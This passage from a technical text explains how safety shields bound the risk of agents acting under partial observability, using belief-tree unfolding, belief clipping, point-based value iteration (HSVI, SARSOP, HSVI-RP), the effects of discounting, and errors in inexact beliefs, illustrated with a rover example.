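A belief MDP need not be inf-decisive. Bertrand and colleagues give an example with a single action, in which the agent may be in a harmless state or a dangerous one. After n identical signals, the probability of the dangerous state is 2/(3ⁿ + 1), which is 0.5 after one signal, 0.2 after two and 0.071 after three. This probability never reaches zero, so the belief never enters the avoidance set, even if the agent has long been in the harmless state. Assigning each such leaf a value of one treats a nearly harmless belief as a certain violation, so the upper bound does not converge to the true risk.

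They solve this by merging all nearly safe beliefs into a single safe state. They first list the winning supports. A belief is nearly safe, which they call (1−ε)-avoiding, if it assigns a total probability of at least 1 − ε to the states of some winning support. With ε = 1/8, the belief in the example is nearly safe after three signals, so the model is finite.

The main step of the proof is to show that the modified model is inf-decisive. Take any belief b that isn't nearly safe, in a POMDP with N hidden states:

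- Discard the states whose probability under b is below ε/N. Together they hold less than ε, so the remaining states hold at least 1 − ε.
- The remaining states cannot form a winning support, because b would then be nearly safe. Every policy therefore has a positive risk from them.
- By an earlier result on POMDPs, a risk that is positive under every policy cannot be arbitrarily small. It has a minimum that depends only on the number of states and the smallest positive probability in the model, ν.

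Bertrand and colleagues combine these facts into a lower limit on the risk from b, whatever the policy:

β = (1 − ε) · min(ν, ε/N)^(2^(N+1))

A run that never reaches a nearly safe belief repeatedly faces a risk of at least β, so with probability 1 it eventually enters a bad state. Runs of the modified model therefore end in a bad state or in the safe one with probability 1, and the gap between the model's two bounds closes.

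It remains to show that the modification changes little. When the agent reaches a nearly safe belief, it can switch to the policy for the winning support. This policy fails only if the true state lies outside the support, which has probability at most ε. If r̃ is the minimal risk of the modified model, then

r̃ ≤ r* ≤ r̃ + ε

To obtain a total precision of ε, the algorithm allows an error of ε/2 from the modification and a remaining gap of ε/2. The number it returns may be up to ε below the true risk, so a shield should instead add ε/2 to the upper bound of the modified model and compare the sum with λ.

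A shield can also skip the modification and give each nearly safe leaf its own upper value, the probability that the true state lies outside the winning support. The rover can leave safely if it knows which side the pit is on, so it takes the exit that is more likely to be safe, and the leaf value is the probability that the pit is on the less likely side.

The proof shows that a sufficient depth exists, but the depth it guarantees is far too large to use. Suppose the rover's model has four states: the two pit positions, a safe end and a bad end. With ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.01, β is about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁴, and the guarantee that at most 1% of runs are undecided holds only after more than 10⁸⁵ steps. In practice, a designer should watch the gap, which is valid at every depth and may become small very early. When the calculation stops, it also yields a policy whose risk is at most the upper bound, which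 the shield can keep as its fallback.

### Cutting off with a known policy

The 2022 method of Bork and colleagues is a practical version of this idea. It stores each belief once, as a slice does, and uses better leaf values. It takes unexplored beliefs from a queue one at a time and either adds all of that belief's successors to the model or turns the belief into a cut-off. Storm then solves the resulting finite model.

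To compute the cut-off values, the program fixes one observation-based policy, computes its alpha-vector once and averages it under each cut-off belief. This gives a lower bound on the maximal reward and an upper bound on the minimal risk.

The implementation uses a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the latest observation alone. A heuristic derives this policy from the optimal values computed as if the states were visible. Exploration stops when the number of stored beliefs exceeds the number of states multiplied by the largest number of states that share an observation.

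This works quickly on large models. In one network problem with about 20,000 states, the maximum reward is between 557 and 558. Cut-offs gave a lower bound of 537 in 2.3 seconds, while PRISM took 2,355 seconds to find 557. In a version with about 200,000 states, PRISM ran out of time or memory. Storm explored about a million beliefs in 290 seconds and gave a lower bound of 769 on a maximum reward of at most 819.

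The results for minimisation, which a shield needs, are less favourable. PRISM finished five of the seven minimisation problems, and in all five the policy it extracted from its grid gave a better upper bound than the cut-offs. The difference was small in three of them (4.7 against 4.78 and 6.31 against 6.56 on two versions of a grid-navigation task, and 6.32 against 6.34 in a maze). The cut-off bounds were much worse on the other two, both network problems. The cut-off policy is the likely reason, since Bork and colleagues stress that the bound's quality depends heavily on the cut-off values. All seven problems minimise an expected cost, so none tests the method on minimising the probability of disaster.

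A memoryless policy is a particularly poor choice for an agent that has to gather evidence. If the rover remembers only its latest scan, it cannot keep track of its lead. When the lead falls from 2 to 1, the rover would leave by the exit that the latest scan favours, at a risk of 0.85. A designer can avoid this by preparing several policies and giving each leaf the smallest of their averages.

### Clipping a belief to a simpler one

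Cut-offs have trouble with beliefs that converge slowly, such as the one approaching the harmless state in Bertrand and colleagues' example. Exploring further produces more nearly identical beliefs. Belief clipping lets the program link such a belief to the simpler one it is approaching.

As with the grid, clipping b to a candidate belief c removes a total probability Δ and leaves a multiple of c. The smallest possible Δ satisfies

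1 − Δ = min b(s)/c(s), over all states s with c(s) > 0

The simple bound (1 − Δ) · r*(c) + Δ treats the whole removed part as a violation. Bork and colleagues' own bound is finer. Let δ(s) be the probability removed from state s, and let w(s) be the largest probability of reaching a bad state from s under any policy, including policies that see the state. Translated to minimal risk, the bound is

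r*(b) ≤ (1 − Δ) · r*(c) + Σₛ δ(s) · w(s)

The finer version helps if some of the removed states are harmless whatever the agent does, because removing those states adds no error. It makes no difference in the rover's chamber, where a rover that scans forever is sure to be destroyed, so w(s) = 1 for both pit positions.

In Bertrand and colleagues' example, clipping the belief reached after three signals to the harmless state removes 0.071 of the probability. The upper value of that leaf falls from 1 to at most 0.071, and the program can stop following the signals there.

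The probability that clipping removes depends heavily on the target belief. Clipping the rover's belief after one scan to certainty removes only 0.15 of the probability. Clipping it to the even belief removes 0.7, because only 0.3 of the even belief fits under it. Clipping works best when it removes unlikely states and is nearly useless for linking a confident belief to an uncertain one.

Choosing the best candidate takes most of the computing time because it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Even the coarsest grid of candidates raised the running time from 2.3 to 98.5 seconds on the smaller network reward problem and from 290 to 6,640 seconds on the larger one, without improving either bound. In a larger version of the rock-collecting task, however, clipping reduced the upper bound on the cost from 44 to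 26.

For a shield, clipping a belief to a winning support takes the least computation. It needs no candidate grid or further exploration, because the risk from the remaining belief is zero.

### How fast the tree grows

With A actions and O observations, a tree of depth n has up to (A·O)ⁿ leaves. Four actions and five observations give up to 8,000 leaves at depth 3, 3.2 million at depth 5 and 64 million at depth 6. If updating a belief and valuing a leaf took one microsecond, these trees would take 8 milliseconds, 3.2 seconds and 64 seconds to evaluate. In models with many hidden states, a belief update may take much longer than that.

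Merging equal beliefs saves work where they occur. For example, the rover's 512 possible sequences of nine scan results produce only ten different leads. Reusing the previous tree saves very little, only about 5% of the work in the example with 20 successors per belief. After the agent acts and receives an observation, the subtree below that observation is still valid but one level too short, and adding the missing level means calculating 20 new leaves for each old one.

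Allowing an action can take far less work than blocking it. To allow an action, the shield needs to find only one policy with a low enough risk, so the tree needs only one action at each later belief, with all of that action's observations. To block an action, the shield has to show that every continuation is too risky. With four actions, five observations and a depth of 5, allowing an action can take as few as 5⁵ = 3,125 leaves, while a full tree for blocking it has 5 × 20⁴ = 800,000. A program that tries the fallback policy's actions first may therefore find an upper bound below λ long before it could complete the full tree.

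For some tasks, the belief tree is finite without a depth limit. Bork and colleagues (2020) note that a POMDP without cycles has finitely many reachable beliefs, though possibly exponentially many. A mission with a fixed number of steps has no cycles if the step counter is part of the state. If the whole tree fits into memory, all its leaves are final outcomes and the computed risk is exact.

### Computing in advance or at run time

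A designer can unfold from the starting belief before deployment and store the results. The calculation can then take minutes or hours, because the shield only has to look up the current belief during operation. However, the stored model has to cover every action that the shield may allow, including those that a sensible agent would avoid. Long runs also tend to reach beliefs where the unfolding was cut off. There, the stored model gives the risk of only one policy, so the shield has to impose that policy or start unfolding again.

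Unfolding the tree at run time starts from the agent's current belief and excludes everything that can no longer happen. However, the computation must be repeated at every step and finished before the agent acts.

The model may also change. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities while the agent learns, and recompute their shield from the improved estimates with PRISM. Even with visible states, as in their work, deciding when to recompute is one of the main design questions. In a POMDP, each new estimate would change the stored beliefs as well as their risks. A tree built at run time uses the new probabilities immediately, but its leaf values also have to be recalculated, or they may no longer be upper bounds.

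Most shields work best when the computation is split between design time and run time. Before deployment, the designer computes the winning supports and a few good policies with their alpha-vectors. At run time, the shield unfolds a shallow tree and uses these results at the leaves. In the rover example, a well-chosen policy lets the shield decide on the first scan at depth 1, instead of the depth 9 needed with a crude policy.

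The shield should also store the policy on which its latest upper bound is based. If the next tree isn't finished in time, the shield can take that policy's next action without further calculation, and the bound already proved still holds.

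## Bounding risk with point-based methods

A shallow tree is enough if the shield has a good policy for the tree's leaves, but the designer may not know one in advance. Point-based methods find such policies by improving a set of alpha-vectors at selected beliefs. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes the basic scheme, which alternates between choosing beliefs and updating the values at those beliefs, and can stop at any time. The scheme needs a known model with finitely many states, actions and observations.

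Most of these algorithms maximise a discounted reward, whereas a shield has to minimise an undiscounted risk. Minimising swaps the roles of the two bounds, and the lack of discounting removes most of the convergence guarantees.

### Backing up one belief

An exact method computes a vector for each way to choose a first action and a continuation after each observation. With A actions and O observations, a set of k vectors can grow to A · k^O in one step. With three actions and two observations, 3 vectors can grow to 27 after one step, 2,187 after two, and more than 14 million after three.

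A point-based backup adds only one vector, the best one at a chosen belief b. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, give the procedure for rewards. For risk, it runs as follows:

1. For each action a and observation o, calculate the next belief and find the stored vector with the smallest average there. Call it β(a,o).
2. For each action a, calculate a new vector with one entry for every hidden state s. The entry is the chance that a leads from s straight into a bad state, plus the average of the chosen vectors' entries over all surviving outcomes.
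3. Keep the new vector with the smallest average at b and add it to the set.

The second step covers every hidden state, however unlikely at b, so the new vector gives the risk of a complete policy. At any other belief, the shield averages the entries of each stored vector, weighted by that belief, and takes the smallest result as its upper bound U.

For the rover, a vector has two entries, one for each position of the pit. Suppose the designer starts with the policy "scan until one side leads by two, then leave by the better exit". Its vectors are:

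| Situation | Risk if the pit is on the leading side | Risk if it is on the other side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0, scan | 0.0559 | 0.0559 | 0.0559 |
| Lead of 1, scan | 0.0183 | 0.2056 | 0.0464 |
| Lead of 2, leave | 0 | 1 | 0.0302 |

The upper bound for the first scan is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0464 = 0.0559. With λ = 0.05, this leaves the scan unresolved.

The next backup is at the belief with a lead of 2. If the next scan agrees, the rover leaves at a risk of 0.0055; if it disagrees, the rover follows the stored vector for a lead of 1. The new vector has entries 0.0127 and 0.3315, which average 0.0223 under this belief, so scanning again is better than leaving at 0.0302. Backing up the leads of 1 on both sides and then the starting belief lowers the bound for the first scan to 0.0502. A second round over the same beliefs lowers it to 0.0480, so the shield allows the scan. With further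 rounds, the bound approaches 0.0468, the risk of the policy "scan until one side leads by three".

### Why a few beliefs are enough for an upper bound

Each vector is the risk of a fixed policy, so the upper bound holds at every belief, even if the program has backed up only one. Backing up more beliefs can only tighten the bound.

A vector can also be useful far from the belief that produced it. Before any backup at a lead of 2, the vector for a lead of 1 already gives an average risk of 0.0240 there, compared with 0.0302 for leaving immediately. Its policy is to scan once more, leave if the result agrees, and otherwise restart the count from zero. This is safer than leaving immediately, even though restarting the count discards evidence.

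The bound is also inductive if the program keeps the vectors it used to build the others, because the set then contains every policy's continuations. The set must also contain the continuations of the starting vectors' policies. It does if each of those policies repeats one action forever, because such a policy is its own continuation. Smith and Simmons call the corresponding property for rewards uniform improvability and prove that their updates preserve it.

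### Interpolating the lower bound

Adding a vector cannot improve the lower bound, because a vector describes one policy and another policy may be safer. The program instead stores individual beliefs with a lower bound at each and interpolates between them. Minimal risk is concave, so the interpolated value is never too high. A local update at b computes

L(b) = minₐ [ p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · L(b′) ]

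and stores the result as a new point. The method resembles the grid, except that the program picks the beliefs as it meets them.

Finding the best interpolation takes a linear program. The sawtooth bound is a cheaper alternative, which combines one stored belief c at a time with certainty about each hidden state. Let y be the stored bound at c and v(s) the lower bound when the agent knows that the state is s. Then

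L(b) = Σₛ b(s) · v(s) + φ · (y − Σₛ c(s) · v(s)), where φ = min b(s)/c(s) over states with c(s) > 0

The factor φ is the largest number for which φc does not exceed b in any state, and belief clipping uses the same quantity. The program repeats this calculation for every stored belief and keeps the highest result. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) replaced the linear programs with this approximation. Together with better starting bounds and more efficient handling of zeros, this made its solver over a hundred times faster on some problems.

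For the rover, v(s) is zero on both sides, because a rover that knows where the pit is can leave safely. Repeated updates at the stored beliefs give these lower bounds for the first scan:

| Stored beliefs, besides certainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Lead of 0 | 0.0142 |
| Leads up to 1 on either side | 0.0306 |
| Leads up to 2 | 0.0448 |
| Leads up to 3 | 0.0468 |

With λ = 0.04, the third set is enough to block the scan.

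### Choosing where to refine

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004, uses the gap between the bounds to decide which beliefs to update. It runs a series of trials from the current belief. In each trial it follows a single path down the belief tree, then updates both bounds at every belief on the way back up.

When applied to risk, HSVI follows the action with the lowest lower bound, since that action could still turn out to be the safest. If it isn't, further search raises its lower bound until another action has the lowest. If the search instead followed the action with the lowest upper bound, it might never examine a safer action whose upper bound is still loose. HSVI then picks the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, weighting each observation's gap by its probability.

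*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) narrows the search further by trying to sample only beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. These beliefs aren't known in advance, so the algorithm predicts the value of a new belief from earlier beliefs with a similar entropy and a similar initial bound. It searches deeper when the prediction suggests an improvement at the root, and it discards branches once their first action is provably suboptimal. On an underwater navigation task with 2,653 states, SARSOP took 72 seconds to find a policy that HSVI took 720 seconds to find. On a rock-sampling task with 12,545 states, HSVI was faster, taking 250 seconds to SARSOP's 400.

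This focus suits planning better than shielding. A planner follows the best policy, but a shielded agent may take any allowed action and so reach beliefs that SARSOP never sampled. The upper bound is still valid there, but it may be loose enough to block every action. SARSOP's pruning makes this more likely, since it deletes vectors that aren't the best near any sampled belief, including some that other vectors depend on as continuations. The bound may then stop being inductive. HSVI's rule is safer for a shield because it deletes a vector only if another one is at least as good in every hidden state. The designer can also add beliefs from recorded runs of the agent and back them up.

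HSVI and SARSOP are designed to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the best action at the root. A shield must decide whether to allow each action the agent might propose, so it can run a separate search for each one, with that action fixed as the first step.

### What discounting does to a risk bound

With a discount factor γ below 1, a violation at step t counts as γ^(t−1) of a violation. HSVI relies on this discounting to terminate. It ends a trial at depth t once the gap between its upper and lower bounds is at most ε/γᵗ, a tolerance that grows with depth and eventually exceeds any possible gap. If the initial gap is 1 and ε is 0.01, every trial ends within 90 steps for γ = 0.95 and within 4,603 for γ = 0.999, but there is no limit for γ = 1.

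The usual error bound for point-based methods also depends on discounting. If every reachable belief is within δ of a sampled one, measured by the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities, the error is at most δ/(1−γ)² for values between 0 and 1, where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 4, which is useless for a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. A shield does not need this formula, since its vectors are upper bounds however far apart the beliefs are.

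The more serious problem is that an upper bound on a discounted risk need not be an upper bound on the true risk. Bork and colleagues warned in their 2020 work on grids that discounting is therefore inadequate for some safety analyses. Suppose each scan destroyed the rover with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01. A rover that scanned forever would eventually be destroyed with probability 1, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted risk would be only 0.0196, and a shield with λ = 0.05 would accept this policy. A solver that minimises discounted risk also favours policies that delay the violation.

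If runs end within H steps, dividing a policy's discounted risk by γ^(H−1) gives an upper bound on its undiscounted risk. With H = 50, this multiplies the discounted risk by about 1.05 for γ = 0.999 but by more than 12 for γ = 0.95. Another fix is to re-evaluate the discounted solver's policy with γ = 1.

If a task has a safe end, the designer can instead maximise the discounted probability of reaching it. Discounting makes late successes count for less, so the true probability of success is at least as high as the discounted probability. One minus the discounted probability is therefore an upper bound on the minimal risk. The table gives both versions for the original rover's first scan.

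| Discount factor | Smallest discounted risk | 1 − largest discounted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0418 | 0.1748 |
| 0.99 | 0.0457 | 0.0808 |
| 0.999 | 0.0466 | 0.0507 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0467 | 0.0472 |
| 1 | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |

With λ = 0.045 and γ = 0.95, the discounted-risk test allows a scan that the true test blocks. The success version never allows an action that the true test blocks, but with λ = 0.05 it allows the scan only if the discount factor is above 0.999.

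Moving γ close to 1 can make the solver fail. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, ran SARSOP with different discount factors for up to 15 minutes. One task was to cross a 20-by-20 grid without hitting an obstacle, which is possible with a probability of about 0.782. SARSOP's bounds on the success probability were:

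| Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 | 0.380 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 | 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | 1 |

The upper bounds in the first three rows are wrong for the undiscounted problem, although the lower bounds are valid. In Refuel, a smaller task with 208 states, SARSOP's bounds converge to 0.63 at γ = 0.999, below the true maximum of 0.672. At γ = 0.99999, the lower and upper bounds are still 0.20 and 0.98 when time runs out. No single discount factor gives accurate bounds on both tasks.

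### From temporal logic to reaching a set of states

Some specifications involve more than avoiding bad states, such as "visit A and B in either order, and avoid C until then". Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements on the order of events. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the probability of satisfying a formula in this language. Their method has four steps:

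1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads which labels hold at each step. It accepts a run that visits certain machine states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often.
2. Combine the machine with the POMDP, so that each hidden state also records how far the formula has progressed.
3. Find the maximal end components of the combined model, ignoring partial observability. An end component is a set of states in which a policy can keep the run forever. If the component meets the automaton's acceptance condition, its states become success states.
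4. Use SARSOP with γ = 1 to maximise the probability of reaching a success state.

Simple requirements such as "avoid C until A" need only the last step.

In a rock-sampling task with 12,545 states, a rover must collect a good rock and leave without picking up a bad one. In 87 seconds, the method found a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.979, which is within 0.0009 of the best possible. On a drone-surveillance task with only 2,402 states, it ran out of memory after three and a half hours with the gap still at 0.019, because the drone must consider many possible positions of an agent it cannot see. In the grid world, 10,000 simulated runs agreed with the calculated lower bound of about 0.90.

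For a safety specification, the third step can overestimate the probability of staying safe. An agent that sees the state can stay safe in a safe end component, but a real agent may not know which component it is in. For example, suppose a rover is equally likely to be in either of two rooms that look the same. To survive, it must keep its heater on forever in one room and off forever in the other. Each room forms a safe end component, so the method would count both as success states and return a probability of 1, although the rover survives with probability 1/2. For a shield, the success states should therefore be real end states, or the designer should check that the agent can stay safe using observations alone.

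If the success states are sound, a run that satisfies "avoid bad states until the safe end" has no violation, so one minus the lower bound on the success probability is an upper bound on the minimal risk. One minus the upper bound on the success probability isn't necessarily a lower bound on the risk, because a robot that waits harmlessly forever neither succeeds nor violates the specification.

### Removing the discount factor

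If γ is set to 1 in an ordinary solver, its trials are not guaranteed to end. *Goal-HSVI*, by Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, gives an example in which the aim is to minimise the expected cost of reaching a goal. One action costs 1 and never reaches the goal, while repair actions reach it at an average cost of 50. The lower bound starts at 6. Each update adds 1 but interpolates from points with low values, so the bounds along the trial fall to 5.2, then 4.7, and level off near 3.8. The repair actions always look more expensive, so the trial never tries them and does not end.

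Goal-HSVI limits the depth of each trial and keeps a list of histories it has already explored. The depth limit is sound because every action has a positive cost, so very long runs accumulate a high cost and must be rare under a good policy. After 15 minutes, the lower and upper bounds on the expected cost were 12.8 and 15.0 in a 60-state maze, but 13.4 and 66.4 in a 92-state maze.

This HSVI variant is the closest to a shield's problem because it minimises cost. Its upper bound comes from vectors and its lower bound from interpolation, as they do for risk. However, its convergence proof needs every action to have a positive cost, and an action that carries no immediate danger has a risk cost of zero. If a run can reach an end from every state, the designer can meet this condition by adding a small cost to every action. The resulting total is never below the policy's risk, so a shield can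 still use it to justify allowing an action. The rover's safest policy takes about 5.1 actions on average, so a cost of 0.0001 per action raises its total only from 0.0468 to 0.0473.

Ho and colleagues remove the discount for a different goal, maximising the probability of reaching a target. Their algorithm, HSVI-RP, makes four changes to HSVI:

- It stores each belief once, in a graph, so that different histories can share it.
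- It replaces the discounted stopping rule with a depth limit that increases when progress stalls.
- It favours actions and observations that earlier trials have rarely tried, and avoids repeating a loop within a trial.
- It regularly recalculates the upper bounds on success over the whole graph.

The last change deals with loops that can keep upper bounds too high. If two beliefs lead to each other and both have an upper bound of 1, each backup returns 1 again, even if the agent can never reach the target from either. HSVI-RP keeps the upper bounds at the unexplored edge of the graph, resets all the others to their lower bounds and repeats the backups until the values stop rising. A belief can then have a high upper bound only if paths from it lead to the target or out of the explored graph.

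Both bounds on success are valid throughout the search. The lower bound converges to the true maximum if an optimal policy with finite memory exists and the search considers every action. The experiments used a narrower choice of actions, so the convergence proof doesn't cover them. The upper bound may never converge. When success is converted to risk, the lower bound on success becomes an upper bound on risk, which the shield uses to decide which actions to allow.

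| Task | States | Bounds on largest success probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks12 | 6,553 | 0.75 to 0.75 | 2.8 seconds |
| Refuel8 | 470 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 seconds |
| 20-by-20 grid | 401 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 seconds |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 2 hours |
| Refuel20 | 6,834 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 23 minutes |

The advantage over breadth-first exploration is large on the easier tasks. For Rocks12, HSVI-RP needed 770 beliefs, while Storm's cut-off method explored two million and reached a lower bound of only 0.63. On the drone task, SAYNT, which combines a search for small controllers with Storm's belief exploration, found a slightly better policy than HSVI-RP in seven minutes, with a success probability of 0.890. Ho and colleagues suggest starting HSVI-RP from such a policy, since HSVI-RP's default starting policies succeed with probability zero in most problems. The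 failure probability of the best drone policy lies between 0.043 and 0.116, so it is unclear whether any policy could meet a shield's failure threshold of 0.1.

For a specification that only forbids bad states, loops can keep the upper bound on risk above the true risk. Suppose the rover is outside the chamber, where it can wait safely, and the only stored vectors belong to policies that enter. The upper bound is 0.0468, and backing up "wait" returns 0.0468 every time, although the true risk is zero. The program has to add a vector for waiting forever, with its exact risk of zero, or recognise the belief support as winning. It shouldn't estimate that vector by simulating a finite number of steps, as HSVI-RP does for its starting policies, because that leaves out later violations.

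### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Krale and colleagues improve the bound that SARSOP interpolates from, which for a shield is the lower bound on risk. Their tighter informed bound assumes that the agent learns the state two steps late instead of one. In their guessing problem, the hidden state switches with probability 0.2 each time the agent waits. With a discount factor close to 1, the upper bound on the chance of a correct guess is about 0.8 with a one-step delay and about 0.68 with a two-step delay. The true chance is 0.5. The two-step delay therefore raises the lower bound on the risk of a wrong guess from about 0.2 to about 0.32. SARSOP converged faster with their bounds on a wide range of benchmarks, and the benefit grew as the discount factor approached 1.

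The longer delay doesn't change the rover's bound for the first scan, which stays at 0.0199. The pit never moves, so the rover knows as much if it learns the pit's position two steps late as it does one step late. The same is true of every posterior-deterministic POMDP, because an agent that knows the current state in such a model will also know every later state. A variant that also interpolates from the initial belief raises the rover's bound to 0.0241.

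For this class of models, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that, like HSVI-RP, explores forward from the current belief and maintains lower and upper bounds on the largest probability of reaching a target. Unlike HSVI-RP, it guarantees that both bounds converge. To handle loops, it examines the belief supports in which the agent can remain. Inside such a loop, either the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs or it can collect evidence until it is almost certain which group of mutually indistinguishable states contains the true state. In the second case, the algorithm can split the belief into those groups and continue with each separately.

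## Running the test when the belief is inexact

All the bounds so far assume an exact belief, which a deployed shield rarely has. It may store a sample of states instead of a full distribution or round small probabilities, and it usually relies on sensor probabilities estimated from data. An action can then pass the test at the calculated belief but fail it at the true one.

### Particles, rounding and estimated sensors

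When a model has too many states to list, a shield can use a particle filter, which keeps N sampled states called particles. At each step, the filter moves every particle at random according to the transition probabilities and weights it by the probability of the observation just received. The weighted average of α(s) over the particles estimates a policy's risk. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) uses such averages to check that each belief along a predicted run gives the safe states enough probability. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) similarly handles an unknown number of obstacles by requiring the total weight of the particles in the failure region to stay below ln(1/(1−τ)), which is 0.0513 for a permitted risk τ of 0.05.

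An average over particles estimates the risk but does not give an upper bound on it. Suppose the rover has a lead of 2 and the particles are independent draws from its true belief. The better exit has a risk of 0.0302. With 50 particles, there is a 22% chance that none of them has the pit behind that exit, in which case the shield calculates a risk of zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, the chance that an estimate from N particles is too low by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). If the estimate is 0.0302, the shield can add at most 0.0198 to it without exceeding λ = 0.05. For the inequality to guarantee that this sum is an upper bound with probability 0.999, the shield needs about 8,800 particles.

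Real filters don't draw from the true belief, so their error bounds need further conditions. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proves such bounds for planning with weighted particles. The bounds require that the particles move independently, that the ratios between observation probabilities are bounded, and that the distribution from which the filter draws its particles covers the true belief.

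Coverage matters because, as *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) points out, later observations cannot correct a belief that gives probability zero to a possible state. If all the rover's particles have the pit on the left, further scans change only their weights, and the filter keeps giving that location probability one whatever the scans show. Rounding a small probability down to zero has the same effect, so a designer should round it to a small positive number instead.

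Adding particles does not correct a wrong sensor model. Suppose the rover's scanner is right 80% of the time, but the shield's model uses 85%. At a lead of 2, the pit is behind the better exit with probability 1/17, or 0.0588, so the risk of leaving exceeds a threshold of 0.05, although the shield calculates it as 0.0302. The risks calculated for the stored policies are also wrong. Scanning until one side leads by 3 has a true risk of 0.0619 from the start, not 0.0468. No other policy has a lower risk with this scanner, so a shield with the correct sensor model would block even the first scan.

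### A safety margin on the threshold

Suppose the designer can show that the calculated belief b̂ is within a total variation distance e of the true belief. The action risk changes by no more than this distance, so the shield can safely use the test

allow a if U(b̂,a) + e ≤ λ

This test tolerates an error of 0.0032 for the rover's first scan at λ = 0.05 and an error of 0.0198 for the better exit at a lead of 2.

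The margin can be much smaller if the upper bound comes from an alpha-vector whose entries are close together, because the margin is then e times the difference between the largest and smallest entries. At a lead of 1, the policy of scanning until one side leads by three has entries of 0.0290 and 0.0833. A belief error of 0.05 adds 0.05 × 0.0543 ≈ 0.0027 to the calculated risk of 0.0371, and the shield can allow the scan. With the full margin of 0.05, the sum would be 0.0871, and the shield would block it.

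Such a margin covers only errors in the current belief. If the sensor probabilities are uncertain, U must also be an upper bound for every sensor the designer considers possible. For a scanner with accuracy anywhere between 0.80 and 0.90, the bound for the first scan is 0.0619.

*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the same idea to continuous motion. It uses calibration data to find a bound on the estimation error that holds over a whole series of times with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the obstacles by this bound and keeps the estimated state clear of them, so the true state stays safe until the end of the horizon with at least that probability.

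### How an unlikely observation enlarges an error

A negligible error in the belief can become large after one observation. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.01, but the shield's belief assigns the fault a probability of 0.005. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine has the fault and 0.01 if it doesn't.

| | True probability of the fault | Shield's probability | Error |
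|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| After an alarm | 0.476 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| After no alarm | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The alarm multiplies the error by 33 because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, which is only 0.0189 here. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that an observation of probability Z multiplies the total variation error by at most 2/Z, which limits the error in the example to 0.53. Sprungk gives a similar bound, also proportional to 1/Z, for errors in the sensor model. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove lower bounds which show that the posterior's sensitivity to these errors does in general grow as Z approaches zero, so it isn't an artefact of loose upper bounds.

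A shield can calculate Sprungk's bound as it runs, since the bound also holds with the value of Z computed from the inexact belief. But the bound soon becomes useless if it is applied at every step. If every observation has probability 0.5, the bound quadruples at each step, so with an initial error of one in a million it exceeds 1 after ten steps.

The average over observations behaves better, though it can grow too. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give an example with three states in which one observation raises the expected error from 0.15 to 0.186, measured as half the sum of the differences. They prove that an observation multiplies the expected error by at most 2 − δ(Q), while the random transition before it multiplies the error by at most 1 − δ(T). Here δ is the smallest overlap between the outcome distributions of any two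 states, for the sensor Q and the transitions T. If

(1 − δ(T)) · (2 − δ(Q)) < 1

the filter gradually forgets a wrong starting belief. The rover doesn't meet this condition. Its scan distributions overlap by 0.3, but the pit never moves, so δ(T) = 0 and the product is 1.7.

If the expected error shrinks by a factor c < 1 at each step, new errors of size e add up to at most e/(1 − c) on average. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013) uses such a contraction to bound the accumulated error of a program that replaces its belief with a simpler one at every step. The condition is stricter for a wrong model than for a wrong starting belief. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) replaces 2 − δ(Q) with 4 − 3δ(Q) in the factor. In its example, with overlaps of 0.71 and 0.32, this raises the factor from 0.49 to 0.88.

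A shield cannot rely on these averages alone, because it must decide after a particular observation. In the alarm example, the observation reduces the expected error from 0.005 to about 0.0036, but after an alarm the error is 0.165, and that is when the shield's decision matters most. The same difficulty arises in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026). Its filter keeps a selected group of particles safe between two measurements, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for that interval. To extend the guarantee beyond that interval, the paper has to assume that a new measurement never moves the belief into the unsafe set.

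### Keeping a set of beliefs

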